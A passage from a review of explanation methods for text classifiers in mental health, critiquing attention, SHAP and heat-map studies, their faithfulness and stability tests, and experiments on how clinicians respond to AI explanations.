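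They do not say which texts served as the reference or how the software treated the gates, although both choices affect the scores.

Three psychiatrists rated the top 15 words for each condition and judged 88.7% of them (about 40 of 45) clinically meaningful. Their ratings agreed well (Fleiss's kappa of 0.76). Choi and colleagues conclude that the network learned signs of real symptoms rather than accidental features of the data.

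The ratings cannot establish this because they measure plausibility. Psychiatrists can judge whether "panic" is related to anxiety, but not whether the network used the word as the score suggests. A simple classifier that counted words would probably produce a similar list and receive a similar rating. The study did not ask the psychiatrists to rate words from another classifier or explanation method, which would have shown how much the 88.7% depends on this network and on SHAP.

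The top word in each list also names the condition. The psychologists who assigned the labels had read the same transcripts, so the network may partly have learned to detect words such as "depressed" or "addiction", whoever says them. The transcripts include both speakers, Choi and colleagues do not mention removing the counsellor's turns, and their word lists do not separate the two. A counsellor's question such as "Have you been feeling depressed?" might then raise the score whatever the client answers. Vyalla and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers can exploit the interviewer's prompts in a widely used set of depression interviews, and the therapist's turns alone were informative in the General Psychotherapy Corpus.

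### False alarms for addiction

A plausible word list does not guarantee accurate classification. The classifier flagged 529 sessions for addiction, and 148 of these (28%) were false alarms, compared with 12% for depression. A flat LSTM gave 188 false alarms for addiction, so the hierarchical design reduced the number but most remained.

Choi and colleagues attribute the 148 false alarms to everyday mentions of words such as "drink" or "game", which the network may treat as signs of addiction. These words are close to "alcohol" and "gaming", two of the five words with the highest SHAP values, and the researchers also describe "drink" as a main basis for the network's judgements. If they are right about the false alarms, the words that make the explanation convincing also cause the errors.

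The study does not test this account, although it could have. SHAP scores for the 148 sessions would have shown whether such words were estimated to raise the probability. Removing the words and rerunning the classifier would have shown whether the flags depended on them. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a single SHAP value cannot show whether a client merely mentioned a drink or craved one.

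The word "quit", one of the top ten for addiction, raises the same problem with timing. A psychiatrist would reasonably call it meaningful, but a client who quit drinking ten years ago and one who cannot quit now may both use it. A list of words averaged over all sessions doesn't show whether the network can distinguish between them.

In ordinary use, a larger share of the flags would probably be wrong, because addiction is likely to be less common than in this dataset, where 27% of sessions are positive for it. If 50 of 1,000 clients had an addiction and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would correctly flag about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 116 others. Counsellors would then mostly see explanations of false alarms, which the psychiatrists did not rate.

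Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Choi and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.93 for addiction, but their counts of right and wrong predictions give 0.87. For depression and anxiety, the counts give higher accuracies than those reported.

### How the probabilities changed during one session

Choi and colleagues also plot the three probabilities over one session with a client in the depression group. They describe the plot as part of the SHAP analysis, but it shows the network's probabilities, so it is a prediction trajectory.

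Over the first three of the session's 12 segments, the probability of anxiety rises from about 0.35 to 0.50, depression varies between 0.30 and 0.40, and addiction falls from 0.33 to 0.10 or less. Depression then rises from about 0.50 in the fourth segment to more than 0.70 in the fifth, around when the client says "I want to die" and "I'm hopeless". Anxiety falls to around 0.20. From the seventh segment on, depression stays above 0.80 and ends above 0.90, while anxiety drops below 0.10 and addiction settles near 0.01.

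Unlike the word lists, the plot shows a counsellor when the prediction changed and which remarks came at that point. Choi and colleagues suggest using such curves to follow clients in real time and decide when to intervene. They interpret the early rise in the anxiety curve as a first danger signal. However, all three probabilities start near 0.3, close to the share of sessions that are positive for each condition, so the opening values may mean only that the network had little evidence yet.

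A live version would also have to work using only the transcript so far. Choi and colleagues do not say whether they ran the BiLSTM separately on the transcript up to each point. If they ran it on the whole session, the early values could reflect remarks the client had not yet made.

The fall in anxiety is harder to explain clinically. Choi and colleagues emphasise that depression and anxiety often occur together, and a client saying "I want to die" is not evidence that the client is less anxious. The fall might instead come from the labels. The study reports 484 sessions positive for depression, 487 for anxiety, 448 for substance use and 242 for none of them. These add up to 1,661, the total number of sessions, so no session has more than one positive label.

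Yet the study also reports 186 sessions with two or three conditions and another 378 with "other partial overlaps", a category that three yes-or-no labels cannot produce. The published counts therefore cannot all be right. If most sessions did have a single label, the network could have learned to treat evidence for depression as evidence against anxiety, and the crossing curves would reflect that rule instead of a change in the client. Inspecting the labels would show whether most sessions had only one.

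One session cannot show how often a pattern like this occurs. Averaging the curves across all sessions in each group would be more informative, especially for clients with both conditions, whose two curves should rise together.

### Newer classifiers of posts and hospital notes

Some newer systems quote evidence instead of scoring words. In *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) use transformers to decide whether a post shows a symptom from the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. If it does, the system also copies out the sentences that show the symptom, such as "I absolutely hate myself". Bao and colleagues evaluate the quotations by their overlap with sentences people selected, and by asking experts.

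In some versions, a separate model supplies the quotation without access to the classifier's computation, so the quoted evidence may not have affected the decision. The systems also explain only positive results, so missed cases get no explanation.

Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) also use transformers, applying them to hospital notes in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*. They studied 4,584 US veterans who died by suicide and 22,657 living veterans from the same hospitals with similar scores on an existing risk model. The labels are therefore based on an outcome rather than on someone's reading of the text. The classifiers used about 1.8 million notes from the 30, 90 or 270 days before the death or a matching date, excluding the last six days.

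A transformer turns each note into the average of its word vectors, a single vector with 768 entries. A set of decision trees estimates the risk from this vector, and the method then averages the estimates across a patient's notes. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores the order of the notes, although a note's meaning may depend on what came before it.

Predictions from text alone were weak, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64, partly because the matching removed differences that the existing risk model already captures. The best of three transformers beat word counts in seven of nine comparisons, usually by a small margin. Adding information such as age, diagnoses and medication to word counts gave the highest AUROC, 0.751. The best transformer in the same group of patients reached 0.748.

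The explanation has two steps. SHAP first finds which of the 768 entries most affected the decision trees. The software then scores each word by how far its own vector lies from the note's average in those entries. There is some justification for this. If $m$ is the average of $n$ word vectors and $x_j$ is the vector of one word, leaving that vector out changes the average by

$$\frac{m - x_j}{n-1},$$

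so the words farthest from the average would change it most. But in a note of 500 words, the change is only 1/499 of the distance. A decision tree responds only when a value crosses one of its thresholds, so leaving out even a top-scoring word may not affect the prediction. The distance also does not show whether the word raised or lowered the risk.

The highest-ranked words for one transformer include "harm", "suicide" and "attempt", but also "minute", "bed" and "date". For another, the list begins with "call", "name", "note" and "veteran". Words about skin and bowels also appeared across groups of notes. Levy and colleagues suggest that these may point to chronic illness or to care after an earlier suicide attempt, a possibility they did not test. They also trained the models on individual notes, so a routine note about a wound counted as a positive example if the patient later died by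 suicide.

The word "suicide" is ambiguous in a hospital note. A clinician may write it because a patient has a plan, because a routine form includes a question about suicide, or to record that the patient has no such thoughts. A high score for the word would look convincing in all three cases. Levy and colleagues removed frequent function words, including "was", before the transformers processed the notes, which can erase tense and, if the removed words included "not", negation.

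To protect patients, the researchers had a language model rewrite each note, then computed new scores for the rewritten text. The published word maps therefore explain predictions about the rewritten notes, not the clinicians' originals.

### Labels and checks in each application

In this table, only Amini and Kosseim tested an explanation by changing the classifier's input text, and their classifier is not recurrent.

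| Study | Text | Model | Source of labels | Explanation | Check on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and Kosseim | Reddit posts | Convolutional network (not recurrent) | Self-stated diagnoses | Attention over posts | Classifier run on top-weighted posts only |
| Uban and colleagues | Reddit posts | Hierarchical LSTM | Self-stated diagnoses | Attention, groups of final states | Researchers' interpretation |
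| Han and colleagues | Tweets | Attention layers (not recurrent) | Self-stated diagnoses | Attention over tweets and metaphors | Researchers' interpretation of two users |
| Shen and colleagues | Interviews | BiLSTM for text, GRU for audio | Questionnaire scores | Attention, not displayed | None |
| Saxena and colleagues | Reddit posts | Three recurrent networks, one convolutional (not recurrent) | Trained annotators | LIME, integrated gradients | Similarity to annotators' reasons |
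| Bao and colleagues | Social media posts | Transformers (not recurrent) | Human annotation of symptoms | Quoted sentences | Overlap with human selections, expert review |
| Yang | Weibo posts | LSTM autoencoder | Annotation reviewed by psychologists and psychiatrists | Attention, not displayed | None |
| Vyalla and colleagues | Interviews | Graph network (not recurrent) | Standard clinical assessments | Symptom marks and their triggers | Ranking of triggers |
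| Choi and colleagues | Korean counselling sessions | Hierarchical BiLSTM | Two clinical psychologists | Deep SHAP, attention, trajectory | Three psychiatrists' ratings of top words |
| Levy and colleagues | Hospital notes | Transformers and decision trees (not recurrent) | Deaths by suicide | Word scores based on SHAP, topics | Researchers' interpretation |

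## Checks of whether the explanations are faithful and stable

Several tests of an explanation can be run with only the trained model and some texts, without labels showing which words should matter. Each test checks for a property that a good explanation should have, so failing it counts against the explanation, but passing it does not prove that the explanation is faithful.

### Keeping or removing the highlighted words

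Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words are enough to reproduce the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens without them. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, use these formulas:

$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_H)\bigr)$$
$$\text{Comp} = \max\bigl(0,\; p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x_{\setminus H})\bigr)$$

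Here $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts for the full text $x$, $x_H$ contains only the highlighted words, and $x_{\setminus H}$ contains all the others. A good explanation should score high on both measures.

The client who said "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March" had a 0.31 probability of depression, so the predicted class is "no depression", with a probability of 0.69. Suppose one explanation highlights "not since March" and another highlights "hopeless":

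| Highlighted words | Probability from these words alone | Probability from the other words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not since March" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| "hopeless" | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0 |

"Not since March" does better on both measures. Removing "hopeless" raised the probability from 0.69 to 0.75, but the word scores zero because the formula turns every rise into zero. A word that counts against the predicted class therefore gets the same score as a word with no effect.

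The two measures can also give conflicting results. If a client says "hopeless" three times and any one mention is enough for the prediction, highlighting a single mention gives high sufficiency but a comprehensiveness near zero. Highlighting the entire text guarantees a sufficiency of 1, so a fair comparison needs explanations of equal length.

### Why deleting words can mislead

A classifier trained on whole counselling sessions has probably never received a text as short as "not since March", so its output for those three words partly reflects how unusual the input is. When the probability falls after a deletion, the score does not show whether the cause is the missing information or the damage to the text. The same problem probably explains why occlusion failed the subtraction test with known answers.

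Deleting the same number of randomly chosen words gives an imperfect baseline for the damage, because most of those words are function words. Removing whole turns leaves readable sentences but cannot test single words. An engineer can also retrain the classifier on shortened texts so that such texts are no longer unlike its training data, but this produces a new network, which may rely on different evidence from the one in use.

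### New seeds, random weights and small edits

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. An engineer can train the same design on the same data with several seeds and compare the explanations for one text. If the networks all classify a client as depressed but the heat-maps highlight different words, the explanation method may be unreliable, or the networks may have learned to use different words. Either way, a clinician should not read one heat-map as a fact about depression, because another training run would have produced a different one.

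Replacing the trained weights with random numbers destroys what the network has learned, so a heat-map that hardly changes afterwards cannot reflect that learning. This test needs care with an LSTM, because even an untrained one gives recent words more weight. If its forget gates start near 0.5, only about 0.1% of a word's direct influence remains after ten more words. A gradient-based heat-map may therefore highlight the end of a transcript both before and after training.

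Small edits test stability more directly. Changing "I felt hopeless" to "I was feeling hopeless" should leave both the prediction and the explanation nearly the same. Stability scores typically divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input or the output, so a lower score means a more stable explanation. The edit has to preserve the meaning, since deleting "not" is also a small edit but should change the explanation. Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable regardless of how the model made its prediction.

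### The case against attention on recurrent classifiers

Researchers have debated attention weights the longest. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that this debate mostly concerns simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention layer, so the debate's findings apply more directly to recurrent networks than to transformers.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent classifiers with attention on film reviews, news, tweets and hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

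Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between attention and gradients. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is based on whether two methods rank each pair of words in the same order. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. For BiLSTMs on the discharge summaries, the average τ was 0.38 to 0.47, so the two methods agreed on about 69% to 74% of pairs. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.68 and 0.81.

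Gradients and occlusion agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. Unimportant words ranked in arbitrary order could lower τ, but this noise should have affected all three comparisons.

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held much of the weight. They also searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original $\alpha$:

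$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\; \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. The search found very different weights for many texts. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times.

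An attention heat-map can move from one end of a text to the other while the prediction stays almost the same. Suppose a BiLSTM has spread the evidence so widely that three hidden states would give scores of −2.0, −1.9 and −2.1 if each had all the attention weight. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then give a score of −2.00 and a probability of 0.119, while weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give −2.07 and 0.112.

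In one task, however, changing the attention weights usually did change the prediction when the classifier had decided that a discharge summary belonged to a patient with diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words almost always indicate diabetes, so the prediction fails when those words lose their weight. A depression classifier might respond the same way when a client names the diagnosis, but not when the evidence is spread across the text.

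Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on notes from intensive care and from hip or knee surgery patients. The average τ for BiLSTMs was between 0.24 and 0.49, and very different attention weights again left the prediction unchanged in most cases. They also replaced the attention weights of trained networks with weights derived from a logistic regression on word counts. AUROC changed by at most 0.05 on any task and rose slightly for complications after knee surgery.

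In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test, which checked whether attention ranks the hidden states correctly but not whether each hidden state represents its word. They set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would shrink in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training.

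Serrano and Smith found that in hierarchical networks with recurrent layers, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of documents neither removal changed the predicted class. They then removed items in order of attention until the class changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In every design whose layers mix information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

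The recurrent layers were part of the problem. In networks that attend over single words, changing the predicted class required removing far more attention weights with a bidirectional GRU than with a convolutional layer, which combines only neighbouring words. Networks with neither layer required the fewest removals. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent layers spread the evidence from a few words across many hidden states. A heat-map of attention over those states is therefore a poor guide to which words influenced the classification.

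### The reply and what remains of each side

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention correlates weakly with other measures, but object to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with learned parameters. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so there may be no single network that would produce all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

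One way to test whether a task needs learned attention is to give every hidden state the same weight. This lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on a task that separates chronic from acute anaemia. On two news tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01. If a network performs equally well without learned weights, changing them will have little effect. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) raises the same objection to conclusions drawn from text classification.

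This objection seems harder to apply to clinical notes. Jain and colleagues found that attention raised the AUROC of an LSTM from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death within a year. Part of this gain may come from averaging hidden states across the text, which gives early words a shorter route to the output. Comparing the model with one that uses equal weights would separate this effect from the benefit of learned weights.

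Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight networks with different random seeds. The attention weights were fairly consistent on short film-review sentences but varied a lot between seeds on summaries of patients without diabetes. It is therefore less surprising that a search can find very different weights for those summaries, which weakens Jain and Wallace's argument. The variation also makes the weights from a single network a less reliable explanation to show a clinician.

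Finally, they tested whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately, with each word's weight fixed in advance. One set of weights came from an ordinary LSTM, and another from an LSTM trained to imitate the ordinary one's predictions while using different attention. The table shows the simple model's F1.

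| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights helped on every task, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three tasks. On anaemia, however, they did just as well, so a clinician could receive two different but equally useful heat-maps for the same prediction.

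Later studies narrowed the dispute further. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained networks to attend differently on text classification, but the method failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also trained recurrent classifiers on masked language modelling, in which a network predicts words hidden from it. Networks trained to imitate these classifiers with different attention then generally had to depart further from the original predictions, except in one case on the diabetes data.

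Jain and Wallace's main warning still holds for recurrent classifiers. A large attention weight on a word does not justify saying that the network made its prediction because of that word. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion without relying on artificial alternatives to the learned weights. The reply to Jain and Wallace shows that learned weights are not arbitrary and that their value depends on the task. In a counselling classifier, heavily weighted turns are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for evidence, but they still have to be removed or changed to find out whether they affected the prediction.

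### Attention in a Korean diabetes study

*Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used data from the Korean national health survey to identify people with diagnosed or treated diabetes. The data were a table with one row of answers and measurements for each of 33,065 people. The study used no text or recurrent models, and its data had no time dimension, though clinical researchers may take it as evidence about attention in general.

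Kim and colleagues deliberately included fasting blood glucose, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. All four attention models were accurate, with AUROCs between 0.948 and 0.976, but none ranked glucose among its six most important variables. The variables they did rank that highly included the amount of walking, flu vaccination and home ownership. Conventional statistics ranked age first and glucose second.

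The ranking was also unstable in two models. Across ten training runs on different parts of the data, their attention weights had average correlations of only 0.01 and 0.10. The other two models, which treat each weight as uncertain, had correlations of 0.99 and 0.66, but they spread attention almost evenly across the variables. Their concentration index was about 0.01, close to the 0.008 that 127 equally weighted variables would give.

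The study gives good reason not to use attention to discover risk factors, but it provides less evidence about whether attention is faithful to the model. A model can predict diabetes from variables other than those with the largest individual effects, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the conventional ranking. Removing glucose and rerunning the models would have tested whether they relied on it.

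The treatment of missing data is another reason to doubt the explanations. Kim and colleagues scaled ordinary values to between 0 and 1 but entered missing ones as 99,999. Since the models multiply each value by its attention weight, a missing value could have an enormous effect even with a small weight. Training may have adjusted the weights to handle these large values, regardless of each variable's medical importance.

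### Transformers and the reasons that experts give

Results on transformers do not carry over directly to recurrent networks, but they do show whether better performance has brought more faithful explanations.

Metzner and colleagues studied transformers that read pathology reports and identify where a cancer started. Specialists had highlighted the words that justified the diagnosis, on average about 14 words, or 4% of a report. The researchers trained separate copies of a model on full reports, on the highlighted words alone, and on reports without the highlighted words. They tested every copy on full reports:

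| Training text | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| Highlighted words only | 0.801 | 0.437 |
| Reports without the highlighted words | 0.881 | 0.553 |

The words that experts considered decisive were hardly necessary for good accuracy, probably because other parts of the report contained similar evidence. The poor result for highlighted words alone is harder to interpret because that model was trained on passages of about 14 words but tested on reports of about 550, so unfamiliar input may explain some of its errors. Since each row of the table is a different model, the table shows how much information the passages contain, not which words the full-report model used.

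Adding the highlighted passages to the training data made the model's attention overlap more with the experts' choices. This makes its heat-maps more plausible but, given the doubts about attention, not necessarily more faithful. Adding the same number of new reports instead gave higher accuracy (0.903 compared with 0.888).

Work on depression sometimes uses the word "faithfulness" for agreement with experts. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, asked three language models to explain the signs of depression in 1,017 social media posts. Their faithfulness score, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.62, is the share of expert-highlighted phrases that appear in the explanation, so it measures plausibility. GPT-4.1, one of the three models, also judged the explanations for coherence, and they scored at least 4.93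 out of 5, so a coherent explanation could still omit about half of the phrases the experts had highlighted.

### Stability in transformers

Explanations can get worse while classification performance stays the same. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a legal transformer with and without a penalty meant to reduce bias. The penalty did not make the predictions fairer or change classification performance, but it worsened the sufficiency of SHAP explanations for all five seeds. The texts were court judgments, so the size of the effect may differ for clinical notes. Still, a clinic that updates its classifier needs to test the explanations again, even if performance has not changed.

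In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) tried to make explanations more stable for a transformer that identifies Alzheimer's disease. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They hoped each feature would represent one concept, which would make attributions steadier.

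The autoencoder alone did not improve stability under input changes. With a standard gradient-based method, the stability score was about 5.6 with or without it (lower is better). A second network, which learns to combine six attribution methods, lowered the score to 5.1 on its own, and the two together lowered it to 1.6 for patients and 1.0 for controls. The published training formula contains the reciprocals of the stability scores. Taken literally, this would reward instability, so it is unclear exactly what the combining network learned to do.

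On a second dataset, the combined method's scores were even lower. The explanations were stable even though the transformer, without further training, was only 55% accurate, compared with 72% on the original data.

### Whether language models know their own reasons

Large language models can state their reasons in words, but in an experiment by Bolla and colleagues on medical exam questions, removing a cited anatomical term changed the answer in only 31.8% of cases. Removing a cited symptom changed it least often, in 19.2% of cases. Two models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%.

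The cited concepts seemed to matter more when the answer was wrong. Removing one changed 39.8% of wrong answers and 21.2% of correct ones. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler possibility is that wrong answers are less certain, so any change to the question is more likely to alter them. Some of the changes may also have been due to chance, since one model gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs on unchanged questions.

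Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoided deletions. They gave 18 language models short profiles, including those of patients with possible heart disease or diabetes, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. An observer then predicted the model's answer for a similar profile from the same dataset, once with the explanation and once without. The observers were five language models, not people, and at least three of them were also among the 18. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

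$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

An improvement from 80% to 85%, for example, removes a quarter of the errors and gives a score of 0.25.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about that model that another model's explanations lack.

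The explanations could also mislead observers. In about 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, and 15% for the smallest, all five observers made the wrong prediction after receiving the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve.

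These results do not contradict those of Bolla and colleagues. A model may cite three symptoms that all support its answer, so that removing any one does not change the answer. The list may still help an observer predict the model's answer for a similar patient. The studies also used different models and kinds of question. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its utility, which is whether it helps a person achieve a goal. Better predictions are evidence that an explanation contains information about the model's behaviour, but they do not show how the model computed its answer.

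A recurrent classifier outputs probabilities and cannot describe its reasons, so none of this evidence supports heat-maps of its predictions. The prediction test would still work for heat-maps. A researcher could show people the heat-map for "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March", ask them what the classifier will output for "I have felt hopeless since March", and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw only the first sentence and its score.

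## What clinicians do with explanations, and what a screening decision needs

A heat-map may help people predict a classifier's output without helping a clinician decide which clients to call. To make that decision, the clinician has to recognise when the classifier is wrong. In most studies of explanations in mental health, clinicians instead report which format they prefer or whether they would trust a tool. Experiments that record decisions come mainly from other branches of medicine, and their results are mixed.

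### Trust that clinicians state

Kelly (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online therapy service. During the interviews, the psychologists tried a pilot tool on four invented patients. The tool predicts whether a patient needs treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It uses questionnaire answers and background details, not text, and its network is not recurrent.

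The network first turns each questionnaire into a score resembling the totals that psychologists already use, and a simple final layer combines the scores. The display lists what counts for and against each prediction. The software also runs the network 100 times, randomly switching off a few of its units each time, and plots the resulting probabilities. A wide spread indicates that the prediction is uncertain.

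The psychologists said these displays helped them trust the tool, but only for low-risk work such as sorting patients before an interview. They also wanted safeguards, such as a flag for suicide risk, and ongoing evidence of how well the tool performed. Their answers describe what would make a tool acceptable in one clinic, but do not show whether the psychologists would notice a wrong prediction.

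Their trust may not extend to a heat-map of an LSTM either, because the scores in the Danish tool are part of its calculation, whereas attribution methods estimate each word's contribution after the LSTM has made its prediction.

Clinicians' opinions of advice can also depend on who they think gave it. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of notes about a hypothetical patient with depression. They gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written the summary, whether or not its information was correct.

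### Which formats clinicians prefer

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of displaying SHAP scores for a system that classifies interview transcripts by whether the person is at high risk of psychosis. The system divides each interview into 15 symptom areas, and a language model summarizes each part. Versions of the transformer BERT then classify the summaries. SHAP therefore scores the language model's words, which may differ from the words the person said.

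Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each explanation format was, from 1 to 5. A bar chart of individual words averaged 2.18 and a heat-map of the text 2.50. A bar chart of symptom areas averaged 3.71, and the single sentence with the highest score averaged 4.25. The highest-rated format combined the symptom chart with a short narrative written by a language model, and averaged 4.32.

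These ratings favour explanations organised by symptom, but they do not show that such explanations are more faithful. All the formats start from SHAP scores, so if those scores are high for the wrong words, a fluent narrative may make the error harder to notice. Averaging can also hide evidence, because a symptom area with one sentence at +0.4 and another at −0.4 has the same average as an area with no evidence. The study did not test whether any format improved decisions.

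Saidi and Almulla (2026), in *R-GCRED*, report a similar preference among raters who judged explanations of text from depression interviews and social media. Their system uses a language model to extract quotations about particular symptoms and then predicts depression from them. On a five-point scale, raters gave LIME explanations an average of 3.42, SHAP explanations 3.68 and the cited evidence 4.46. The cited evidence had its largest advantage in how easily a reader could trace the explanation to the source text, which is unsurprising because the system quotes that text.

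Raters also scored usefulness for decisions, where the cited evidence averaged 4.31 and SHAP 3.55, but these scores are opinions rather than a record of decisions. Saidi and Almulla do not say who the raters were when they describe the comparison. Three of their other results tables have titles beginning with "Expected", so it is unclear whether those figures are measurements or projections.

A separate panel of three mental health experts, one of them a co-author, rated 120 pieces of extracted evidence without comparing them with SHAP or LIME. The average rating was 4.04. The lowest average, 3.84, was for whether the system had correctly judged the direction and strength of the evidence. This judgement matters because the system could accurately quote a sentence such as "I felt hopeless last year, but not since March" and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

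*PIFU*, by Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang, describes a plan for 12 psychologists and psychiatrists to rate 200 written explanations of depression and anxiety classifications. The clinicians would score each explanation from 1 to 5 for consistency, reliability and professionalism. The paper reports no ratings, so it doesn't show what clinicians think of the explanations.

The method also has problems. It combines the reliability ratings $\beta$ and professionalism ratings $\gamma$ of $C$ explanations into a plausibility score:

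$$\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{\sum\beta \oplus \sum\gamma}{\sum \beta\gamma}$$

The paper does not define $\oplus$. If it means ordinary addition, worse ratings produce a higher plausibility score. Two explanations rated 5 on both scales would score 0.2, while two rated 2 on both would score 0.5. The proposed faithfulness test adds an explanation to the model's input and counts it as faithful if the importance of the input features hardly changes, so a sentence that the model did not use would also pass.

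### Decisions about antidepressants

For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) recruited 220 clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists, to select antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician made five choices without help and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made one in three of them wrong.

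Five specialists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without help, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357. With recommendations, they averaged 0.356, although following every recommendation would have given 0.667. The averages for each type of explanation were:

| Explanation | With a correct recommendation | With a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
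| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: the model used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features: four items from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The feature explanations are the closest to word scores. When they accompanied wrong recommendations, clinicians chose significantly worse drugs than they did without help, so the explanations did not protect them from bad advice. This does not establish that the explanations made the choices worse than wrong recommendations alone did. Wrong recommendations without an explanation also lowered the average, and the difference between 0.298 and 0.262 is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure.

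Clinicians' confidence hardly changed either, averaging 3.67 out of 5 without help and 3.62 with wrong recommendations. Their confidence is therefore a poor sign of whether the advice has misled them.

Clinicians' ratings of usefulness also did not match their behaviour. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful, yet they chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. A random choice among the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, so careless answers may explain part of this result.

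In a reply, *When is accuracy off-target?*, McCradden (2021) argues that even the best systems will sometimes be wrong, so clinicians must be able to recognise and reject incorrect predictions. By that standard, a tool that helps on average can still be unsafe if its errors are persuasive.

### Decisions about biased predictions

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians detect a biased model. In the experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' respiratory failure. About half saw the model's predictions with heat-maps on the chest X-rays, and the others saw only the predictions.

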